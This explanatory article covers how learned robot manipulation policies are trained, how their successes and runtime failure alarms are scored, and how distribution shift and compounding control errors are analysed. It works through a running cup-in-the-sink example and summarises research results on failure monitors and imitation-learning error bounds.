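# Monitoring, testing and auditing learned robot policies when conditions change and tasks grow long

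## How learned robot policies work and how their failures are counted

For decades, most robot arms repeated motions that engineers had programmed for one fixed setting, such as an assembly-line station. A growing number now run a *policy*, a learned program (in practice a neural network) that maps what the robot senses, and any instruction, to its next movements. A policy can clear a table without motions programmed for that table, but it can also fail in ways its developers did not foresee. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) judges the most capable policies to be far less reliable than humans, and lists changes in an object's shape or position, in the lighting and in the wording of an instruction among the things that still cause them to fail. Engineers test policies to find such failures before deployment, monitor them to catch failures during operation,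 and keep records for reconstructing failures afterwards.

Most of what follows uses one example. A robot arm with a gripper stands at a kitchen counter, with one camera above the scene and another on its wrist. A person types "put the cup in the sink".

### From demonstrations to movements

Training a policy for the cup task usually starts with people controlling the robot to do the task. In *imitation learning*, the network learns to reproduce what the operators did in these recorded demonstrations. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a cheap rig for recording them. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, two larger "follower" arms copy them joint by joint, and a computer records the joint positions and four camera feeds 50 times a second. About ten minutes of demonstrations per task were enough for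 the robot to slot a battery or open a condiment cup in 80 to 90% of attempts.

Training then works much like text prediction. For each recorded moment, the network receives an observation *o* (images and joint positions) and an instruction *ℓ*. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), the log-probability that the policy π assigns to the actions *a* that the person took. This objective doesn't measure whether the cup reached the sink or whether anyone was hurt. Success affects training only through the choice and labelling of the data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. For its last training stage, they kept only successful robot episodes below a length limit. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a later model from the same company on failures as well. They labelled episodes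 with a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained mistakes. At run time, the prompt requests quality 5 and no mistakes.

Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. The cameras and joint sensors deliver an observation, the policy outputs target positions, motor controllers drive the joints towards those targets, and the movement changes what the cameras pick up next. If the gripper nudges the cup, the next image shows the cup in a new position, perhaps one where no demonstrator left it. One error can lead to more in this way, which is called compounding error and has its own section below.

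Most current policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out part or all of it before the policy processes new images. Zhao and colleagues introduced chunks to reduce the number of successive decisions in a task, called the *control horizon*. Using *k* actions per chunk cuts both the control horizon and the opportunities to drift off course *k*-fold. In π0.7, a chunk holds 50 actions, of which the robot executes 15 or 25, and most of the robots run at 50 actions a second. At that rate, a two-minute kitchen task takes 6,000 actions but only 240 decisions if the robot executes 25 actions per chunk.

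Acting in chunks makes the robot slower to react. For half a second the arm follows a plan based on an outdated image, and computing the next chunk takes more time. Ai and colleagues trained for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Adding that to the half second, an action late in a chunk can depend on an image about three quarters of a second old. If somebody reaches for the cup during that time, the policy has no input that shows it.

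### The models most studied

A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a policy built on a pretrained vision and language model. It takes images and a written instruction, often with the robot's joint positions, and puts out robot actions. The pretraining gives it some acquaintance with cups and sinks from the web before it meets any robot data. Three VLA models recur throughout the research on failures:

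- OpenVLA, which *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced, is an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations; it turns one image and an instruction into seven numbers that move a single arm, about six times a second.
- π0, from *π0* (2024), takes two or three images, an instruction and the joint angles, and puts out chunks of 50 actions; its developers trained it on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations.
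- π0.5 extends π0 with data from other robots and the web, and can tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were absent from its training data.

π0.5 also splits the work in two. Given "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the cup", and then generates the chunk from that subtask and the current observation. The original instruction does not reach the part that produces movements. So the cup task can go wrong in two quite different ways: the model writes "pick up the plate" and the arm executes that flawlessly, or it writes the correct subtask and the gripper misses.

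Newer models have overtaken all three. Physical Intelligence followed π0.5 with π0.6 and, in April 2026, π0.7, which folded laundry on a type of robot that had no laundry-folding examples in the training data. By September 2026, the public board of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated manipulation tasks, ranked DM0.5, GalaxeaVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 above π0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks without any robot training. It came first with an average success rate of 22.48%, against 19.34% for DM0.5 and 6.91% for π0.5, but it reached only 4% on tasks that need precision. The comparison is not quite even, because the language models received written task descriptions that the other policies did not. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied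 Policies*, combined Astra with π0.5 and reached 48% on a subset of RoboDojo. Much of the evidence on monitoring comes from the older VLA models, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a controller like Astra, which fails at different things.

### Counting successes

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, from start to success, failure or timeout. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that meet the task's success rule. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats each rollout as an independent toss of a biased coin, and the experimenter estimates the unknown chance of success from the number of successful rollouts. The number of rollouts is often small. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) uses 20 per method on most of its tasks, so the outcome of one rollout shifts the success rate by five percentage points.

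The same rollout can count as a success or a failure depending on the success rule. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), a rollout succeeds if the success condition holds at any moment. If the arm lowers a cup into the sink, then catches the handle while withdrawing and flips the cup onto the floor, the rollout succeeds under this rule but fails under one based on where the cup ends up. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticizes many papers for not defining success at all, and describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. Evaluators need to decide before such a test whether one cube on the counter makes the attempt a failure. Otherwise, the result will depend on the scorer's mood.

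Evaluations also need a rule for timeouts. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* counts a robot as having failed if it stays stuck on one stage for 30 seconds.

Success rate is also different from partial credit. Black and colleagues score their dish task out of eight, with one point for each of four items picked up and one for each placed in the sink. A robot that always places three items in the sink and never touches the fourth would score 75%, but its success rate would be zero if success means placing all four.

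### Counting alarms

A *runtime monitor* is a program that runs beside the policy and raises an alarm when its checks indicate that the rollout is failing or will fail. Monitors are also graded by whole rollouts. The *true alarm rate* is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any time, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts in which it does so. Agia counts this way. If a monitor checks every decision in a 240-decision task, a single alarm is enough to make a successful rollout count as a false alarm.

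Many monitors compute a failure score at each step and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The invented numbers below cover ten rollouts of the cup task, five successes and five failures.

| Outcome | Highest score in each rollout | Alarms at threshold 0.50 | Alarms at threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 | 1 (false alarm rate 20%) | 2 (false alarm rate 40%) |
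| 5 failures | 0.25, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 | 3 (true alarm rate 60%) | 4 (true alarm rate 80%) |

Lowering the threshold catches one more failure but also flags one more success. Researchers can compare monitors without choosing a threshold by using *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a monitor scores a random failure above a random success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has 25 possible pairs of one failure and one success, and the failure has the higher score in 19 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.76. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLA models, also calculates ROC-AUC from the highest score in each rollout, as this example does.

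The chance that a particular alarm is real depends on how often the policy fails, so none of these figures gives it to an operator. At the 0.50 threshold, the monitor looks respectable on the table's even split of successes and failures. With a better policy that fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, the same monitor catches 30 of the failures but also raises 190 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

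Counting true alarms also leaves out timing, because an alarm at any moment in a failed rollout counts as true, even one that sounds after the cup has shattered. *SAFE* therefore also reports the average detection time over failed rollouts. Detection time is the point at which the score first crosses the threshold, as a fraction of the rollout's length, and a missed failure is entered as 1.

### Three senses of safety

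A high success rate does not make a robot safe, and "safe" itself covers several properties. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, distinguish three:

- *Action safety* concerns the physics: the arm avoids collisions and stays within its force and joint limits. It does not ram the tap or crush the cup.
- *Decision safety* concerns whether the act is right in its context. A smooth, collision-free movement that empties a cup of boiling water into the sink is wrong if a child's hands are there. Their own example is a soft toy on a hot stove.
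- *Human-centered safety* concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. An arm that hesitates and then darts may never touch anyone, and the person at the counter still cannot tell when it is safe to reach for a plate.

Kim and colleagues regard action safety as relatively well understood, because control engineers have long had methods for enforcing such limits. But a given robot may not use these methods. π0.5 sends its targets to simple motor controllers with no collision detection in between, and Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment when they tried language models on real hardware. Decision safety is harder to enforce from outside, since a filter that checks distances and forces cannot detect that the cup is full of boiling water.

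A robot can complete its task unsafely or fail safely. Suppose the arm picks up the cup, swings it at full speed a few centimetres past a child's face and sets it down in the sink. This rollout counts as a success. If a monitor had sounded as the arm passed the child, the usual scoring would count a false alarm, because the task succeeded. In another rollout, the gripper closes on air beside the cup, tries again and runs out of time without moving it. This counts as a failure, although nobody was at risk. A test of safety needs its own written rule for what counts as harm or danger, applied to successes as well as failures.

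### Why rollback and exact replay do not carry over

When a robot mishandles a physical object such as a cup, engineers can't roll the scene back to a saved state or replay exactly the same input until they find the fault, as they commonly do when a software program misbehaves.

Agia describes failures in deployment as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. A robot cannot undo breaking a cup or scalding someone's hand. Even stopping has consequences when the gripper is holding a full cup above someone's foot.

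Replaying recorded motor commands on a real robot may not reproduce the original result, because the starting scene is hard to restore exactly. In simulation, a fixed random seed restores the same scene each time, but in the real experiments of *Memory Without Curation* an operator resets the scene by hand before every rollout. This introduces small differences, and *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* says it is easy and commonplace to change the starting conditions by accident. In fine work a few millimetres decide the outcome, so the arm may miss a cup that it grasped in the original rollout.

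An investigator can instead feed the recorded images back through the policy, but this has limits. π0 builds each chunk from random noise, so the same image can yield a different movement unless the log also holds the noise. Once the policy's output differs from what the robot originally did, the remaining images no longer show what the robot would have seen. A simulator can estimate what might have happened next, but its accuracy depends on how well it models the grip, the friction and the weight of the water in the cup.

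## Distribution shift, and why unfamiliar input is not the same as failure

A robot may reliably put cups in the sink in one kitchen, but the next kitchen will have different tiles, lamps and cups. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in a policy's training data and the conditions it runs in. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) define it as a difference between training and use in the probability distribution of pairs of an input *x* and its correct output *y*. For a policy, *x* is the observation plus the instruction, and *y* is the right action.

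In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes, but the right response to each input, p(*y* | *x*), does not. For example, new tiles behind the counter change what the camera sees but not how the arm should move. In a *concept shift*, the right response to an input changes, often because of something the sensors do not pick up. An opaque cup full of water can look just like an empty one, but the arm has to keep the full cup level. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs generally work only for covariate shifts. They would miss the full cup because it looks familiar.

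### The kinds of shift

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts by whether they change the images, the instruction or the movements an expert would make. One shift can change several of these, and the taxonomy has 22 narrower categories. The table classifies shifts in the cup task the same way. Its first seven rows are the kinds of shift in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark.

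| Kind of shift | In the cup task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Background | New tiles behind the counter | Images |
| Camera | Somebody has bumped the overhead camera | Images |
| Lighting | Evening, with one lamp on | Images |
| Image noise | A grainy or blurred picture | Images |
| Object layout | The cup stands on the other side of the sink | Images, movement |
| Wording | "Pop the mug in the basin" | Instruction |
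| Starting pose | The arm starts folded instead of extended | Images, joint readings, movement |
| New object | A wine glass instead of a cup | Images, instruction, movement |
| New task | "Rinse the cup" | Instruction, movement |
| Wear or changed dynamics | A joint no longer stops where it should | Movement, and sometimes nothing in the input at first |

Wear can be especially hard to detect from the inputs. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) models two faults. Suppose the policy commands an elbow angle of 30 degrees. With a biased motor controller, the elbow stops at 32 degrees and the joint sensor reads 32, so the reading shows the error. If the sensor's zero has drifted by two degrees instead, the elbow also stops at 32, but the sensor reads 30, as it would have in training, so only the camera images contain any evidence of the fault.

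Some changes come and go within a working day. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists motor heating, current limits and supply voltage as things that alter a robot's motion without necessarily causing a fault. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) simulates friction, play in the gears, flexing joints and unexpected payloads.

In all these cases the shift comes from the surroundings, the user or the hardware. A policy can also cause a shift through its own errors, such as knocking the cup over (see the next section). A monitor that checks only the first image can catch the new tiles but will miss the toppled cup, which appears midway through the task.

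### New input and failed task

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* estimates whether an input is unlike the training data by some stated measure, while a *failure predictor* estimates whether the rollout will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) defines failure prediction as estimating, from everything recorded so far, whether the policy would fail to complete the task if it continued until the time limit.

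Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, drew a similar distinction for image classifiers. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. An ideal monitor would reject every input outside the scope, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects every input outside the training distribution. When engineers retrain the model and its scope changes, the OOD detector's boundary stays the same.

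The boundary between familiar and OOD input is also hard to place. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and it is not obvious at which step the photographs became OOD. The team also simulated a perfect OOD detector that used each image's known origin. Even when the OOD images showed only kinds of object absent from training, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images.

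A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" must misclassify a frog, but a robot policy may still succeed on input unlike its training data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a two-armed robot to stand up a fallen cup and wipe up the spill, using only white and grey towels. With a green towel, it still succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, first with unaltered images and then with a black rectangle covering part of each image. Together, the two experiments include both successes and failures on familiar input and on unfamiliar input.

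| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | OpenVLA with unaltered images: 57 of 100 episodes | OpenVLA with unaltered images: 43 of 100 episodes |
| **New input** | Spill and green towel: 38 of 50 rollouts | OpenVLA with the black rectangle: 83 of 100 episodes |

A perfect OOD detector would flag everything in the bottom row, and a perfect failure predictor would flag everything in the right-hand column. Their results would differ for the 43 failures on familiar images and the 38 successes with the green towel.

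Xu and colleagues also tested a second policy, trained by a different method, on the spill. With the green towel it succeeded in only 26 of 50 rollouts. The towel was equally new to both policies, so its novelty cannot explain the difference in their success rates.

### VLA-Scope

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured novelty and failure on the same rollouts. They ran OpenVLA on ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and applied the seven kinds of shift from the top of the first table, with 20 rollouts for each combination of shift and task. Of these 1,400 shifted rollouts, 751 succeeded and 649 failed. They used 500 unshifted starting inputs as the familiar cases.

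Their system has two stages. The first runs once, before the robot moves. It averages OpenVLA's internal representations of the first image and the instruction, and a simple classifier (logistic regression) turns the result into a probability that the input is out of distribution. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the system passes the most likely kind of shift to the second stage. Otherwise, it gives no failure score, which doesn't mean it predicts success.

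The second stage updates a probability of failure after every action from the tenth onwards. It uses another logistic regression with three kinds of input:

- the predicted kind of shift;
- 14 features of the actions so far, such as how large the movements are, how abruptly they change and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing;
- a running average of OpenVLA's internal state, compressed to 32 numbers.

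Zhu and colleagues trained both stages on nine tasks at a time and tested them on the tenth.

The OOD detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.945, flagging 84.6% of the shifted inputs and 6.2% of the unshifted ones. Its detection rate varied widely by type of shift: 100% for camera, 93.5% for starting pose, 91% for background, 89% for noise, 85% for wording, 72.5% for lighting and 61% for layout. These figures probably overstate how well it detects novelty in general, because it was trained on labelled examples of the same seven types. A simpler detector that had only unshifted inputs for comparison reached a ROC-AUC of 0.818.

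The kind of shift partly predicts the outcome. OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of rollouts with a camera shift but only 27.5% of those with a layout shift. Still, every kind of shift produced both successes and failures on every task, and a predictor that used only the kind of shift had a ROC-AUC of just 0.674.

Evidence from the rollout itself helped more. Zhu and colleagues tested the failure predictor on all 1,400 shifted rollouts, whether or not the first stage had flagged them. Its ROC-AUC was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. No rollout had finished by then, so the improvement comes from the extra evidence. Later scores are harder to compare because successful rollouts drop out as they finish. After 200 actions, only seven eventual successes were still running, alongside all 649 failures.

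The predictor had a ROC-AUC of 0.850 but still raised many false alarms. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it raised an alarm at some point in the first 60 actions in 542 failures (83.5%) and 381 successes, a false alarm rate of 50.7%. Many of these alarms were brief, and at the sixtieth action only 12.5% of the successes were above the threshold. One of them was a rollout under changed lighting in which the robot paused during its grasp and then finished the task. In one failure that the predictor missed at the sixtieth action, the robot had looked normal up to then, but it barely moved for about the next 110 actions and ran out of time.

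### Stopping at every novelty

Suppose an engineer drops the second stage and stops the robot whenever the first one flags the input. This would stop 1,184 of the 1,400 shifted rollouts, of which 604 would have failed and 580 would have succeeded. The true alarm rate would be high, at 93%, but the false alarm rate would be 77%. Flagged rollouts fail only slightly more often than shifted rollouts overall, 51% compared with 46%. Another 45 failures would occur among the 216 rollouts that were not flagged.

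Stopping a robot whenever its input is unfamiliar becomes less worthwhile as policies improve. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a newer policy, succeeded on 8,027 of the 10,030 shifted tasks in LIBERO-Plus. A perfect novelty detector would have stopped all 10,030, losing about four successes for every failure it prevented. The trade-off also depends on the kind of shift. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of tasks with changed lighting, so nearly every alarm about lighting would have been false. It succeeded in 66.0% of tasks with a changed starting pose.

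Some of these false alarms may still deserve attention. On real robots, Xu and colleagues found that successful rollouts in changed scenes were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) also found that a shift can substantially change how the robot moves even when it completes the task. An arm that moves jerkily may be worth stopping, but the success labels in VLA-Scope do not show how many of the 580 successes involved such motion.

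VLA-Scope's first stage classifies the shift only at the start of a rollout, from the opening image, so it cannot detect later changes. In some simulated tests, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through the rollout to imitate a bump. If the first stage had passed the opening image as familiar, the failure predictor would stay off for the rest of the rollout. The same would happen if somebody switched off a light or the gripper knocked over a cup. Rerunning the classifier on later images may not fix this, because it learned only from starting images.

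### The case for novelty as a warning

A failure predictor that learns from past failures needs examples of them, and nobody has examples of a kind of failure that has not happened yet. This is Xu and colleagues' main argument for novelty detection, which needs only successful runs. Even on the simple task of putting a square nut on a peg, a single policy let the nut slip early or late, left it tilted in different ways, or never picked it up. Collecting and labelling a full set of such failures is slow and may be impossible, and Römer and colleagues add that provoking them can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

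Failure detectors can work reasonably well. The best detectors in each of Xu and colleagues' tests averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing gives 50%.) But when the team set the alarm thresholds using only successes from familiar scenes, most detectors did worse in the changed real-world scenes and sometimes flagged nearly every success as a failure.

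*SAFE* takes the opposing view that a generalist policy meets new tasks so often that treating everything unseen as a failure is too restrictive. Its detector learns from both failed and successful rollouts. The strength of this objection depends on the robot's job. If a robot folds one type of towel on one table, an unfamiliar scene is rare and a pause does little harm. The objection is stronger for a household robot because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, every home differs from the place where its developers trained it.

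According to *SAFECAST* (2026), failure predictors calibrated only on unshifted rollouts can warn late or not at all when the images or the instruction change. This suggests that a novelty score could also indicate when the failure score may be unreliable.

Novelty can also be one of two conditions for an alarm. FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, raises one only when the observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy's action chunks, sampled repeatedly for the same observation, have been highly uncertain. A green towel alone would not trigger it if the sampled movements formed a clear plan. However, FIPER misses failures in which the policy confidently does the wrong thing in a new scene, or is uncertain and fails in a familiar one. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) also pair a novelty score with a second detector in *VLA-FAIL*, and they found that the two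 catch different failures. That is a reason to let either one raise the alarm, though this leads to more false alarms.

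## How small control errors compound over time

Demonstrators rarely knock a cup sideways, so their recordings contain little about what to do when one is tipping. *Compounding error* occurs when small action errors move the robot into unfamiliar states like this, where it is more likely to make further errors, and the errors grow. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about how fast the error grows with task length and why executing actions in chunks helps.

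### The classic bound

Ross and Bagnell proved the classic result on compounding errors in 2010. It concerns *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, which only trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and builds on it.

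Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). On the states that the expert visits, the cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. A limit on its extra cost follows in three steps:

1. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the first error falls on any given step is therefore at most about ε.
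2. After an error at step *t*, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε carries no information about its behaviour there. In the worst case, every step from *t* to the end costs 1, which adds up to *T* − *t* + 1.
3. Multiplying the chance by the damage and adding over all steps gives ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

The published bound is a little looser, with the policy's expected cost exceeding the expert's by at most ε*T*². One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the policy can err, and the other from the number of steps over which an error can keep adding cost. Ross and Bagnell also found a problem in which the excess cost grows with the square of *T*, so a small ε alone cannot guarantee slower growth.

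In the table, ε = 0.001 and errors are assumed to be independent until the first one occurs. At 50 actions a second, 300 steps take six seconds and 3,000 take a minute.

| | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no error at all | 74% | 5% |
| Expected wrong steps if each error lasts one step | 0.3 | 3 |
| Expected wrong steps if the policy never recovers from its first error | 41 | 2,051 |
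| The bound ε*T*² | 90 | 9,000 |

Compounding is the difference between the second and third rows. When the task becomes ten times longer, a policy that recovers at once makes ten times as many wrong steps, while one that never recovers makes fifty times as many. The fall from 74% to 5% is not compounding, because more steps would mean more chances to err even if every error were harmless. The bound guarantees nothing once *T* exceeds 1/ε. In the last column it is above 3,000, which is the most wrong steps a 3,000-step task can contain.

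A real robot falls between the two rows, because it can recover from nudging a cup a few millimetres but not from smashing it. Developers who check a policy's predictions against held-out demonstrations are estimating ε, or something close to it. That check covers only the time before the first error, so a low value is weak evidence about how the policy will perform on a long task.

### DAgger

The extra cost can grow with *T*² because nobody has taught the policy what to do after an error. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is Ross and colleagues' way of teaching it:

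1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

If the policy nudges the cup in step 2, the nudged cup enters the training data together with the correction.

The improved bound measures ε on the policy's own states instead of the expert's. It also depends on *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy controls the first ten steps of one rollout and the first eleven of another, and the expert controls the rest, the two rollouts differ only in who chooses the eleventh action. The policy gets that action wrong with probability ε on average, and a mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost. Turning an all-expert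 rollout into an all-policy rollout takes *T* such swaps, so the extra cost is at most *u*ε*T*.

DAgger helps only with errors that an expert could recover from. If an expert can repair any mistake in, say, five steps, then *u* = 5, and with ε = 0.001 the errors add at most 1.5 steps over a 300-step task and 15 over a 3,000-step task, so the bound grows linearly. But if a wrong action can break the cup, *u* may be as large as the whole remaining task, and the bound is quadratic again.

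The guarantee requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. Its ε is the error of the best available policy on all the states gathered, which can be higher than the ε of plain cloning because the states are more varied. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where crashes do no damage. A physical robot can break real cups while making its early mistakes, and a person has to work out the right action for an arm they are not controlling. In a common variant, HG-DAgger, the person takes over when the policy goes wrong, and the computer records the correction.

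### When the length of the task drops out

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a policy needs, and found that the length of the task need not matter. Their training objective is the log-probability of the expert's actions, the same one that the first section described. Their simplest theorem assumes that:

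- the expert is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same state;
- the set of policies that training can choose from includes the expert's own policy;
- the total reward for a rollout lies between 0 and some number *R*, however long the rollout is (for a task that simply succeeds or fails, *R* = 1).

With *n* demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the learned policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most 8*R* ln(2|Π|/δ)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend explicitly on *T*. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, *R* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learned policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 300 steps or 3,000. Each candidate must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do, because otherwise ln |Π| grows with *T*.

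The proof bounds the loss over whole rollouts instead of single steps. A policy can lose at most *R* times the chance that it departs from the expert anywhere in the rollout. This chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's states or the policy's, because the two are identical up to the first departure, so switching to the policy's own states adds nothing to the bound. Training on log-probabilities fits the distribution of entire demonstrations, and the chance of any departure shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

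This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. In the table's terms, ε must fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 to keep the chance of an error-free rollout at 74% over 3,000 steps. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, training can achieve this with the same number of demonstrations, because each one is ten times longer and contains more information.

They also proved that when every step carries its own reward, so that *R* grows with *T*, the shortfall grows linearly. No method can improve on this in general, even one that queries the expert during training, so DAgger loses its theoretical advantage here. Foster and colleagues still think that DAgger probably helps in practice, and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to explain why. The assumption that the candidates include the expert's policy looks particularly doubtful for robots. A person at the controls remembers what happened five seconds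 ago, and a network that receives only the latest image cannot reproduce decisions that depend on that memory. Experts who vary their behaviour also require more data, because the guaranteed shortfall then generally shrinks with 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*.

The shortfall did not grow with task length in tests on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game. The experts in these tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

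### When actions are continuous

Both results so far count each action as right or wrong, which makes sense for a button press but hardly for a joint angle. If the expert commands 30 degrees and the policy commands 30.01, the policy counts as wrong, and by this standard it will be wrong almost all the time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a curve that a learner has to estimate from *n* exact samples. The learner can get within about 1/*n* of the right value, yet its expected rate of exact mismatches is 100%. This means ε = 1, which makes the earlier bounds uninformative. Rounding the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can then compound.

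Their main theorem is about systems that look easy. The dynamics are smooth, deterministic and *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of any push dies away by a constant factor per step. They are stable when nobody controls them and also when the expert does. The expert is smooth and deterministic too. The learner sees only demonstrations, doesn't know the dynamics, and has to produce a "simple" policy, one that:

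- chooses its average action as a smooth function of the current state;
- has no memory of earlier states;
- adds the same kind of random variation in every state, or none.

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of such problems in which a learner with enough data can make its error on the expert's states, ε, arbitrarily small. Yet for any method that produces a simple policy, some problem in the family makes the loss from running that policy over *T* steps at least proportional to 1.05<sup>*T*</sup>ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. Ignoring constants, the bound for an error of 0.001 would reach 1 after about 142 steps.

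In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems and cannot tell which from the demonstrations. A toy version needs only the gripper's sideways deviation from its path, *x*, and a corrective push, *u*.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next deviation | 0.5*x* + *u* | 0.5*x* − *u* |
| Its expert's push | *u* = −0.6*x* | *u* = 0.6*x* |
| Next deviation with its own expert | −0.1*x* | −0.1*x* |
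| Next deviation with the other expert | 1.1*x* | 1.1*x* |

Without any push, the deviation halves at every step in both systems. Each expert shrinks it faster in its own system but makes it grow by 10% per step in the other, so that one millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps. If the experts never leave the path, *x* is always 0, neither of them pushes, and the recordings look the same. In this toy example, a learner could avoid the risk by never pushing. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction uses more dimensions to rule that out, because a policy that never pushes would clearly fail to match the demonstrations. Any simple policy then destabilizes one of the two systems or imitates badly.

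The theorem covers only simple policies, which meet all three conditions, and many real policies break at least one. A policy that executes chunks breaks the second, since each action in a chunk depends on an earlier state. *Diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into actions through a series of small refinements, can break the third, because their randomness varies from state to state. π0 generates whole chunks from noise, so the theorem does not cover it. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself.

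If the dynamics may be unstable, as with a robot that falls over when its motors stop, errors can grow exponentially for every policy and every method that learns only from demonstrations. Another result shows that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. The main theorem proves only that bad cases exist, so it doesn't establish that a given kitchen arm is one of them. Foster and colleagues' walker also has continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the horizon.

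### The dispute over action chunks

Executing action chunks raises the success rate considerably on most benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues originally argued that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to drift. Three newer papers test this kind of explanation and reach different conclusions.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, defend the link to compounding error, but for a different reason. They argue that chunks stop a flawed policy from reacting to its own mistakes. In the toy systems, suppose the policy has copied expert A, but the robot is system B. If the policy corrects after every step, the deviation grows by 10% each time. If it instead plans four pushes at once from a deviation of *x*, as if the robot were system A, the pushes are −0.6*x*,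 0.06*x*, −0.006*x* and 0.0006*x*. The deviation first rises to 1.1*x* and then drops to 0.49*x*, 0.25*x* and 0.12*x*, because the later pushes are tiny and system B's deviation shrinks without correction. Each chunk removes about seven-eighths of the deviation.

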